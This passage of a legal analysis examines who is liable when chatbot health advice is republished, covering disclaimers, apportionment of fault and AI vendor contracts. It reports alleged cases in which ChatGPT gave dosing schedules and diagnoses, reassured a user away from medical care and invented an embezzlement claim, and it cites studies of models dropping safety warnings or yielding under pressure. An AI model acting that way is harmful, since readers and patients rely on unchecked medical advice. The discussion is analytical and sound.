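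The warning is harder to assess. Groban wrote that makers need not warn doctors about risks the medical community already knows, and every doctor presumably knows that AI drafts can be wrong. But doctors may not know that a particular tool tends to underestimate urgent symptoms. If the company's own tests had revealed that tendency, a general notice that AI makes mistakes would probably not be adequate.

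The company's position also depends on how doctors actually use the tool. If the company knows that they approve 60 drafts an evening with one click each, it has reason to know, as Wyeth did, that nobody is making an individual judgment. The doctor remains responsible for the message under malpractice law, and a hospital that employs her may be too.

*A doctor who writes a newsletter* has medical training but isn't treating her readers. She can recognise a dose that is too high for any adult, but she can't know that one subscriber is pregnant and another takes a blood thinner, so she can't make the judgment that Wisdom described. The company should therefore get little help from the rule if the chatbot's advice was dangerous only for certain readers and didn't mention them.

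If the dose was wrong for everybody, her training helps the company more, but she may be writing outside her speciality. An obstetrician who writes about cancer diets is a non-specialist on that subject despite her medical degree, and non-specialists were more likely to accept an AI's mistakes.

A financial adviser who uses a model to draft a letter to one client may satisfy the test as well as the doctor does. She is qualified and knows the client's savings and plans. She can easily catch some errors, such as a wrong interest calculation, but other claims, such as a forecast of next year's share prices, are close to impossible to check. But an adviser who sends the same letter to 5,000 clients has made no judgment about any of them.

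However, the rule would rarely decide the adviser's case, because the client's loss is purely financial and the client would have trouble suing the AI company even without an adviser involved.

*A lay blogger*, such as the wellness writer, fails most of the test. She has no medical training and doesn't know who will read her article. She could have looked up the dose, but someone without training may not realise that a confidently worded answer needs checking.

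The chatbot did warn her to check with a doctor first. But that warning suits someone who plans to take the supplement herself, and it didn't tell her how to advise other people. *Reyes* relied on an earlier vaccine case, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), which held that a maker in this position must either warn consumers itself or oblige its buyer to warn them. An AI company that expects people to publish its chatbot's answers could do something similar, for example by requiring users to keep safety warnings in any health advice they publish. If it had done this and the writer had cut the warning anyway, the company would be in a better position.

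A chatbot company that loses the rule's protection isn't automatically liable, because the reader would still have to prove the rest of his claim.

### People who already know the danger

AI companies may also turn to a related defence, the *sophisticated user* rule, under which a maker doesn't have to warn people who know, or should know from their trade, that a product is dangerous. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said he had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets too hot. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to warn him, because technicians with his training could be expected to know about the gas.

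The learned intermediary rule concerns the person between the maker and the injured person, while the sophisticated user rule depends on what the injured person knew. The sophisticated user rule is therefore almost useless to the company against the hospitalized reader, who never used the chatbot. Most people now know that chatbots make mistakes, but that doesn't help the company because the reader didn't know a chatbot was involved.

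A third rule, for *sophisticated intermediaries*, is more relevant to a developer that licenses its model to another company. California's version comes from *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, and Groban describes it as distinct from the rule for doctors. A supplier can leave the warnings to its buyer if it warned the buyer adequately or knew the buyer already understood the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would be exposed.

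Special Electric supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, a huge manufacturer that knew a great deal about the risks of asbestos in general. The court still refused to rule for Special Electric, because there was no proof that Johns-Manville knew how dangerous this particular type was. There was also evidence that a Special Electric salesperson had called it safer than other types, when it was more dangerous.

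By analogy, a developer would have a good argument that it is relieved of responsibility if it licensed a model to a large hospital group, gave the group test results on dosing errors and required it to warn patients. The argument would be much weaker if the developer licensed the same model to a two-person wellness app with a general notice that the model can make mistakes, and weaker still if its sales team had promised the app's founders that the model was reliable on health questions.

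## What disclaimers do and do not achieve

Almost every chatbot and advice website carries a disclaimer, a statement meant to limit reliance or liability. A disclaimer that would defeat a claim for lost savings may not protect a publisher whose reader is physically injured. People who read what an AI company's users publish may never see the disclaimer the company showed those users.

### Four kinds of notice

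| Notice | Example | What it can weaken | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | "Written with AI" | Reliance on the text as a person's own checked work | Anyone who reads the labelled page |
| "Not advice" notice | "For information only, not medical advice" | The duty of care, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the text | Anyone who notices it, often in a footer |
| Specific warning | "Do not take this with blood thinners" | Breach and causation | Readers, unless somebody cuts it |
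| Contract exclusion | "You use this service at your sole risk" | The damages, or the whole claim | People who agreed to the terms |

An AI label changes what a reader can reasonably believe about where the text came from. Someone who reads "written with AI, not reviewed" can't easily argue that he trusted a nutritionist's judgment. But the label doesn't correct a wrong dose in the advice, so a publisher who had a duty to take care and didn't was still careless.

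A "not advice" notice works best against claims for lost money, where the duty depends largely on whether the adviser accepted responsibility. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* escaped liability with the words "without responsibility". The notice is weaker when the text plainly gives advice. An article that names a dose, a time of day and a number of weeks gives instructions, even with a "not advice" footer. Lawmakers may also deny such notices any legal effect, as New York's S7263 would have done for notices that a chatbot is a machine.

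A specific warning is the most likely of the four to prevent the injury. In court it is evidence that the publisher took care, and if the reader saw it and ignored it, the publisher can argue that the reader's own choice caused the harm. When a product lacks an adequate warning, courts in some US states presume that the injured person would have followed one, and the defendant has to prove otherwise. The hospitalized reader would want a court to extend that presumption to the warning the wellness writer deleted, because otherwise he has to prove that he would have followed it.

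A contract exclusion limits what a company has to pay or blocks the claim altogether. OpenAI relied on such terms against the Raine family, whose son died after using ChatGPT. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company cited its limited-liability clause, its age limit and a term under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". It also argued that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. That argument concerns warnings he saw and doesn't depend on what he had agreed to. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Insurance Journal (2025) that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

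### Warnings that stop at the writer

Before she published anything, the wellness writer probably saw the line near the text box about mistakes, the terms of service, and the answer's own warning to check with a doctor, but her reader saw none of them.

A court deciding whether a reader reasonably relied on the article would look at what he knew, so a warning on someone else's screen can't count against him. He also didn't agree to the chatbot's terms by reading the article. He may have accepted them if he has his own account, but they govern his use of the service, and he wasn't using it when he read the article.

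The company can still use the warnings in its defence, as evidence that it took reasonable care and that the writer knew she had to check. OpenAI's terms in 2023 described ChatGPT as a tool for producing "draft language" and required users to verify it and "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published", according to a court filing on Law360. The writer makes that promise to OpenAI, so her readers cannot sue her for breaking it, but they can use it as evidence. If she had agreed to verify every draft and then published a dose without looking it up, she would find it harder to argue that she had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

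Whether a disclaimer reaches readers depends on where it appears. A line under the chatbot's text box is not copied with the answer. A warning inside the answer is copied with it unless the writer deletes it, a deliberate act she may have to explain in court. The writer's own "not medical advice" footer reaches her readers, but it is lost when another site copies her article without it or somebody posts a screenshot of just the dose.

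### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia ruling in *Walters*, the case about an invented embezzlement allegation, is the strongest evidence that an AI company's warnings can help defend it in court. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, for three independent reasons.

She held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in the position of Frederick Riehl, the journalist, could not have taken it as fact. He had seen OpenAI's general warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had also displayed warnings that it could not open his link or access the internet, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Within about 90 minutes he knew the allegation was false.

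The second ground was fault. Walters was a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Cason found that he could not prove even ordinary negligence, because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to invent things. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI strictly liable, responsible for every mistake no matter how much care it took. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors and warn users as industry-leading, and Walters offered no witness to contradict him.

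Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not requested a retraction, which he needed to do to recover punitive damages.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that, before the ruling, Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The rule against repeating rumours makes this a fair objection in general, but it failed here because the only recipient was a sceptical journalist who checked the claim.

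Riehl never published the allegation. If he had printed it as fact for readers who had not seen those warnings, Walters might well have suffered harm, and two of the three grounds for the ruling in OpenAI's favor would have been much weaker. Walters would probably still have lost to OpenAI, because the ruling on fault concerned OpenAI's own conduct and would have stood. But he would have had a strong claim against Riehl, who knew the allegation was false.

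Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to offer more than limited lessons. He adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, this kind of lawsuit has no future. He also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge its care. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as AI becomes more accurate and people come to treat its answers as authoritative. Believing a chatbot despite its disclaimer becomes more reasonable as the chatbot becomes more reliable.

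### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a pastor with long-running digestive trouble, started using ChatGPT in June 2024. In July 2025 he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to a lack of movement. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. His allegations, set out in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), are unproven.

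Winters alleges that the warnings faded as he came to depend on the chatbot. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, the answer included a line saying it was important to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, ChatGPT was interpreting his prostate test results without that line and offering to help with a treatment plan. In March it wrote him a dosing schedule for two supplements. When he began having dizzy spells in June, it diagnosed a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. His lawyers argue that the one standing label, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info", did not adequately warn of dangerous medical advice. Judge Conway had let the failure-to-warn claim in *Garcia* go forward, though that order concerned a different kind of harm.

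The complaint overstates its case in alleging that the referrals to professionals "disappeared". The lawyers' own account of June 2025 includes an answer that mentions talking to a neurologist, and another about medication that might help "with a skilled provider". But the second answer also assured Winters that he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend, which made its referral a weak warning.

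OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (Quartz, 2026). He cited the terms of service and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs a professional. The terms are a weak answer to hundreds of personal messages that allegedly steered Winters away from medical care. OpenAI has a better argument on causation. People at Winters's church urged him to go to hospital and his wife is a registered nurse, yet he stayed at home, so another warning might have made no difference. His lawyers reply that the chatbot had taught him to discount those people.

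ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the court has joined the case with other ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco. In October, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* described another lawsuit, by David Rosenthal, a Washington man who says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and dosages.

Winters and Rosenthal used the chatbot themselves, but the alleged fading of warnings would also affect republished advice, because a writer who has used the same chatbot for months may get drafts with no warning to pass on. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's usage policies prohibited people from giving others medical advice through ChatGPT until a revision in October 2025. Such a rule helps the company show that it tried to prevent what the wellness writer did, but it helps much less if the company did nothing despite knowing that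 people routinely broke the rule.

### Where the law overrides the notice

In the UK, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Parliament introduced the ban in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, and the version for consumers is now in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The 2015 Act covers website notices that readers are meant to see, even if they never signed anything. A notice that excludes liability for other losses has to be fair.

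In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords rejected an argument that publishers might make about a "not advice" notice, that it excludes no liability and merely stops a duty of care from arising. A surveyor had inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed an unsupported chimney, which later crashed through the roof. The buyer had received his report with a disclaimer. The Lords asked whether the surveyor would have owed her a duty without the notice, decided that he would, and held that it was unreasonable for him to rely on the notice.

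The ban has two large gaps. It applies only to businesses, so it doesn't cover an unpaid hobby blogger. It also doesn't create a duty of care, so if an English court decided that the writer of a general article owed readers none, the ban would not help them. A specific warning differs from an exclusion because it is part of taking care, and these statutes don't discourage it.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to someone injured by defective software. For contracts generally, a 1993 directive on unfair terms lists clauses that exclude a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury among those courts may treat as unfair and therefore not binding. German law bans such clauses outright in standard terms.

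American law has no such general ban. State courts often enforce a signed release for a gym or a ski slope, at least for ordinary carelessness. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required from a patient, because the public depends on hospitals and a sick person can't bargain. A chatbot falls somewhere between a ski slope and a hospital. Its maker will argue that nobody has to use it, while an injured user will argue that millions of people rely on it for medical questions. These rules don't affect the reader of the supplement article, who signed no release.

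Small print also can't make up for a misleading main message. American courts judge an advert by its overall impression. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had posted small cheques to consumers and businesses. Fine print on the back said that cashing one meant signing up for paid internet service. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true. British advertising rules similarly let a qualification clarify a claim but not contradict it. A health site that prints "reviewed by our doctors" under a headline can't undo that claim with a footer saying the content is general information, nor can a footer excuse inventing a doctor. The Munich judges took a similar view of AI summaries when they rejected Google's argument that users could check the links.

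### What researchers have measured

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to successive models, three times each. The share of answers that explicitly stated the model was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, when two of the leading models never included such a disclaimer. Over the whole period, disclaimers were least common in answers about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), where a wrong answer can do immediate harm.

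The drop is real but narrower than it sounds. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues did not count lines telling people to see a doctor as disclaimers, and they used the models through a programming interface, which doesn't show the standing notice on ChatGPT's screen.

*Curbside Chatbots*, a larger audit from November 2026 (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases. An AI judge found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, while only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified. The 85% may be too high, since human coders found such a recommendation in 74% of a sample of answers, compared with the judge's 85%. Chatbots therefore still usually refer people to professionals, though most seldom mention their own limits. The 11% is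 not evidence that disclaimers have become more common since 2025, because mental health questions also drew more disclaimers than most in the earlier study.

When Flathers and colleagues described a case as a clinician would, 66% of answers recommended seeing a professional, compared with 95% when a patient or relative seemed to be asking. Answers to clinicians were also more likely to include doses. For one pair of antipsychotic drugs, 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians included a dose, compared with 4 of 82 to laypeople. A wellness writer who types her questions in a brisk professional style may therefore get exact doses more often and less advice to see a professional, in text that is almost ready to publish. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't test questions from writers.

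Neither study tested Winters's allegation that warnings fade in a long conversation, because the researchers sent each question as a single message. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to ArentFox Schiff. *MedPRESS* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated patients press a model over several turns, suggests that counting cautionary phrases can overstate how safe an answer is. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned risks or recommended a doctor but then gave conditional permission, sometimes with dosing logic. Models also tended to become less cautious when users cited articles, videos or posts. So a reader who quotes the wellness writer's article to a chatbot for a second opinion may get qualified approval of a dose that originally came from a chatbot.

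Readers are poor at noticing bad advice on their own. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 participants answers to real patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. In the first experiment, participants identified the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Across the study, they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice. They also trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. Publishing AI advice under a human name takes advantage of this effect, though the study measured what participants said they would do, not what they did.

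The evidence on whether disclaimers counteract this trust is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings of short advice texts from 52 people and found that a disclaimer's placement made no significant difference to its reported influence. One respondent said the notice made the AI seem aware of its limits, which raised their confidence. The study is small, and its measure looks unreliable because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw a banner at the top.

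A better experiment measured what people did with the advice. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants still followed some of the AI's wrong answers. The doubt in this experiment was attached to a particular answer, unlike a permanent disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

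### The case for disclaimers and the cost of too many

Riehl is a fairly good example of disclaimers working, since he did not publish the false accusation. His own experience probably did more than the notices to stop him, but the notices cost OpenAI almost nothing. A careful writer can also learn from them that checking is her job. If courts gave companies no credit for disclaimers, companies would have less reason to provide them, and Cason was right that nobody could run a chatbot if every error led to liability.

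A company also can't attach a precise warning to each wrong answer, because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. But it can treat questions on dangerous subjects, such as drug doses, differently from questions about film plots.

Warning about everything has drawbacks. In the Flathers audit, one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included a not-qualified disclaimer in 91% of its answers, so the disclaimer couldn't help readers tell a risky answer from a harmless one. People also tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes. Too much caution can also withhold useful information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, the models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. Patients can't prescribe it themselves, but they might want to ask a doctor about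 it.

When a chatbot tells people to see a doctor instead of answering their questions, those who can't easily see one lose the most. If a publisher puts medical warnings on every recipe, readers are more likely to miss the one about a poisonous mushroom.

### What an effective notice would need

A warning can protect readers of a published article only if they see it, so it belongs in the text beside the risky instruction. For advice about a supplement, AI companies could make this more likely by having the chatbot put the warning in the same sentence as the dose, since a writer is less likely to cut half a sentence than a separate paragraph. They could also have the chatbot ask whether the user plans to publish the answer and, if so, write a warning that tells strangers who should not take the supplement at all, what the maximum dose is and which symptoms mean they should stop.

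Warnings also have to stay in view. ArentFox Schiff recommends notices that users can't dismiss and that don't fade over time, and EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* calls for keeping them visible throughout any conversation about health. The studies suggest keeping a short general notice on screen and saving the prominent warnings for doses, drug combinations and decisions about emergency care. Otherwise users will soon stop noticing the permanent notice.

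The publisher is responsible for saying honestly whether the advice was checked. "Written with AI" doesn't tell readers whether a pharmacist corrected the draft or nobody read it. A more useful notice for the supplement article would say, "An AI suggested this dose. I am not medically trained and have not checked it." The notice would have to appear next to the dose, and nothing else on the page could contradict it, including a byline that calls the writer a nutrition coach. In England, it still couldn't exclude liability for an injury if she writes as a business and owes her readers a duty of care. But it would give readers a fair chance to look up the dose before taking it, and having to print it might well prompt the writer to look up the dose herself.

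## How the loss is divided among those at fault

Suppose the hospitalized reader has won every argument so far, and a jury finds that he and all three defendants were careless. It assigns 60% of the fault to the wellness writer, 20% to the deployer, which runs the chatbot, and 10% to the developer, which licenses the model to the deployer. The remaining 10% goes to the reader, because he took a very large dose without asking anyone. His treatment cost $100,000, and the writer, who has no insurance, can pay only $5,000.

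Lawyers call the division of a loss among people at fault *apportionment*. The rules vary so much between US states that the reader could recover $90,000 in one and nothing in another.

### One injury, five results

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main American rules and tests them on mock jurors. Most states use some form of *comparative negligence*, which reduces the reader's claim by his share of the fault. If he is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss, he can claim at most $90,000. How much of that he collects depends on the state's rule for defendants who can't pay.

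Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The writer owes $60,000 but pays $5,000, the deployer pays $20,000 and the developer pays $10,000. The reader gets $35,000 and bears the loss of the $55,000 the writer doesn't pay.

Under *joint and several liability*, the plaintiff can collect the whole $90,000 from any one defendant. The writer has only $5,000, so the plaintiff will pursue one of the companies, which can then ask the other defendants to contribute. The writer's $5,000 leaves $85,000 for the two companies. If they split it according to fault, two to one, the deployer pays about $56,667 and the developer, which was 10% at fault, pays about $28,333, or 28% of the loss.

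Some states *reallocate* the missing money instead. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, everyone else at fault, including the injured person, shares the writer's $55,000 shortfall. The reader is 10% at fault, the deployer 20% and the developer 10%, so the reader and the developer each absorb a quarter ($13,750) and the deployer absorbs half ($27,500). The reader recovers $76,250 instead of $90,000. In 1983, a California appeals court approved a similar split, in which an injured driver who was 20% at fault bore twice as much of a bankrupt defendant's share as a defendant who was 10% at fault.

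Texas makes a defendant jointly liable only if that defendant bears more than half of the fault. In this case only the writer does, and the writer has no money, so the rule does not help the reader.

Maryland and a few other places keep the old rule of *contributory negligence*, under which any fault by the injured person defeats the claim, so the reader who was 10% at fault recovers nothing.

| Rule | Writer pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Reader recovers |
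|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $5,000 | $56,667 | $28,333 | $90,000 |
| Shortfall reallocated by fault | $5,000 | $47,500 | $23,750 | $76,250 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | $5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Any fault by the reader bars the claim | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the writer could pay the full $60,000, the first four rules would all give the reader $90,000. The results differ here because the person most at fault is also the poorest, which is probably common when an individual publishes a chatbot's advice.

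Many states refuse compensation to a victim who bears half or more of the fault, though this does not affect a reader who bears 10%. In California, defendants are jointly liable for medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

English law generally lets an injured person recover the full loss from any one defendant responsible for the same injury. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Legal Statement adds that the injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award, and that a "material contribution" to the harm may be enough for liability. Under the EU's new product directive, companies liable for the same damage are also jointly and severally liable.

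If the author can't be found, the reader can't collect the author's share of the loss, just as when the author has no money. In many several-liability states, a defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to somebody who isn't in court. If the dose had come from a book by "Luna Filby", the deployer could argue that most of the blame belonged to whoever uploaded it. If the jury agreed, the reader would have nobody to collect that share from.

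An employer has to answer for an employee's share of the fault as well as its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and their 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. A court could likewise add editors' fault to that of a publisher like CNET, whose staff edit and post AI drafts.

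### How mock jurors share out the blame

Juries set the actual percentages, and no jury has yet divided the blame for AI advice published under a human name. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment on a similar problem with 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They taught the participants a simplified test for legal fault, then had each one judge two of four invented cases in which someone lost $100,000 after another person used an AI system.

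In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. A calculator showed the result as they typed, and they could change their answers once more.

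Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some blame at least once. They blamed it most often for leaking an author's manuscript and for deleting a shop's data, cases the researchers had written so that the company's system helped cause the harm.

The more important result is how participants reassigned that blame when they could no longer assign any to the AI. Take three participants who all began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another gave the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%, which keeps their original proportions. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, so the deployer's share fell even though this participant had blamed its AI.

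Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user. If the deployer should take on that whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If the AI's share should instead be divided in proportion to the original shares, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

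The 73% figure depends on the legal view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, which nobody had explained to the participants. The 27% figure is better evidence that people judge the humans more harshly when the AI is removed. But that figure may include participants who changed their minds for other reasons, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

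A small change in how fault is divided can substantially reduce what the reader recovers. In the hypothetical supplement case, if the jury moved 10 percentage points of fault from the deployer to the writer, the reader would get $25,000 instead of $35,000 under several liability, because the writer has already paid all she can.

### The diet plan from a friend

One of the four cases closely resembles republished advice. A man with obesity asked a fit friend for a plan to lose weight quickly. The friend got a diet from a chatbot, labelled it as AI-generated and passed it on with the chatbot's warning that anyone with a kidney condition should consult a doctor first. The friend also added his own idea, a weekly 24-hour fast. The man knew he had a kidney condition but had never told his friend. He ignored the warning, fasted, and was hospitalised, with a $100,000 bill.

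With the AI excluded from the list, participants put an average of 64.3% of the fault on the man himself. The friend and the company shared the other 35.7%, most of which must have fallen on the friend. In one of the two groups that judged the case, 49 of 54 answers assigned no fault to the company. The AI was also blamed less often than in any other case, in 9.5% of answers.

Under the average split, the man would receive about $35,700 under ordinary comparative negligence if both defendants could pay. In a state that bars recovery by victims who are at least 50% at fault, he would receive nothing.

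The company's low share doesn't show that a warning protects it when the AI's own advice is dangerous, because the researchers wrote the case so that the diet was safe and the friend's fasting advice caused the injury. The reader of the supplement article also behaved much better than this victim. He knew of no special risk, nobody told him that an AI was involved, and the writer had deleted the warning. A jury that followed the same reasoning should blame him far less and the writer far more.

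A few participants still thought the company could have done better. One first put all the blame on the man, then moved 10% to the company because it could have trained its chatbot to ask about existing conditions. Another cut the man's share from 60% to 45%, which took it below the 50% bar and raised the award from nothing to $55,000. That participant explained that the company deserved a higher penalty, and did not mention the bar.

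Changes like that were rare. Among participants who learned a rule with a sudden cut-off, 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off in the third phase, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. With all four combined, answers favourable to the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise use several liability, already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The researchers expect that jurors would seldom invent fault to reach a rich company. Their evidence is fairly weak, since the results for one rule are compatible with an increase of almost 15 points. The participants also all had university degrees and decided alone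 rather than deliberating as a jury does.

Their proposal would raise the supplement reader's award from $35,000 to $90,000 in a several-liability state, but it would not help a victim whose own share of the fault the jury had inflated. It would also let the reader collect $90,000 from a small wellness app that was 20% at fault, which might put the app out of business.

### What the contracts move

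The law determines who has to compensate the reader. Contracts among the writer, the deployer and the developer can then shift that cost from one to another, and AI companies draft most of those contracts.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), as in the 2023 version, users are responsible for the content and must check an answer before sharing it. They also must not "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not". European users accept the same responsibility for content under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. The wellness writer broke the duty to check, and arguably the rule on human authorship, because a byline with no mention of AI implies she wrote the article. OpenAI could close her account for breaking its terms.

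Other companies have set similar conditions. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibited users from deceiving people by claiming that generated content was solely a human's work. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, went further for health, legal and financial advice to consumers. It required that a qualified professional review the advice before it went out and that recipients be told about the AI. If the writer had met either condition, the reader would probably not have been hurt.

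Those at fault shift the loss to one another mainly through *indemnities*, which are promises to cover someone else's legal bill. A business that uses ChatGPT under the standard terms promises to cover OpenAI's costs from outsiders' claims arising from its use of the service. If the writer had used ChatGPT as a business and OpenAI, as both deployer and developer, had paid $85,000 of the reader's $90,000, OpenAI could demand the $85,000 from her, but she has no money left after paying the other $5,000. A large publisher that had made the same promise might be able to pay the full amount. Even then, many American courts won't read an indemnity as covering a company's own carelessness unless the wording is clear.

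OpenAI promises much less in return. Its terms limit its total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If a writer who had paid $20 a month for the past year wanted OpenAI to share her losses, the company could argue that she can claim no more than $240.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models have a separate agreement. Under the May 2025 version, the customer was solely responsible for its use of the outputs and promised to cover claims related to its own application or content. The agreement limited each side's liability to 12 months' fees, but the limit did not apply to indemnities. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the text, a 12-month cap was still in place this year.

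If the chatbot in the supplement case were a small wellness app built on such a model, the app's owner might therefore pay the developer's $10,000 share as well as its own $20,000. If the owner then claimed against the developer for a faulty model, it could normally recover no more than the fees it had paid the developer that year.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, indemnify business customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with several exceptions, including one for text the customer has modified. So OpenAI may pay the damages if a chatbot's article copies a rival's work, but the customer pays if the article injures a reader. The terms also state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Users of OpenAI's agents are responsible for content the agents share on their behalf, which would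 cover a newsletter that an agent writes and sends by itself.

OpenAI's competitors seem to follow the same pattern. An unsigned State of AI overview reports that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also protect business customers against claims over outputs under certain conditions, and that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability.

The reader agreed to none of these contracts by reading the article, so the $100 cap doesn't limit his claim.

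If the injured reader has his own ChatGPT account, OpenAI might argue that he has to bring his claim in private arbitration, even though somebody else published the answer that injured him. Users in the United States agree to arbitrate disputes "arising out of or relating to" OpenAI's services unless they opt out within 30 days. Disney similarly argued in 2024 that a man couldn't take it to court over his wife's death after a restaurant meal because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. A judge might well find it just as unreasonable to apply a chatbot's terms to an article on someone else's website.

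### Insurance and its new exclusions

In the example, the writer had no insurance. If she had a policy that paid her $60,000 share, the reader would get $90,000 even in a several-liability state. For an injured reader, the writer's insurance can matter more than the apportionment rule.

Insurers have begun to limit this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, including defamation, that arise out of generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These exclusions apply only if an insurer includes them in a policy, so a publisher can find out whether they apply by checking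 its own policy.

If the writer's insurance excluded generative AI, she would have reason to make conflicting arguments. In the reader's lawsuit, she would want to say that the dose was the chatbot's mistake. To her insurer, she would want to say that the words became her own when she edited and signed them, and that the injury arose from her publishing and not from generative AI. The insurer could use her defence in the lawsuit to argue that the exclusion applies.

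AI companies may also find insurance harder to buy, but they have other ways to spread a loss. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries partly because they can insure against them and spread the cost "among the public as a cost of doing business". A company with millions of subscribers can spread an $85,000 bill among them, which a newsletter writer can't do.

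### Who should pay when checking is costly

Economists ask how to divide the loss so that fewer people get hurt. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model for professionals such as doctors and architects, and the model can be adapted to the wellness writer.

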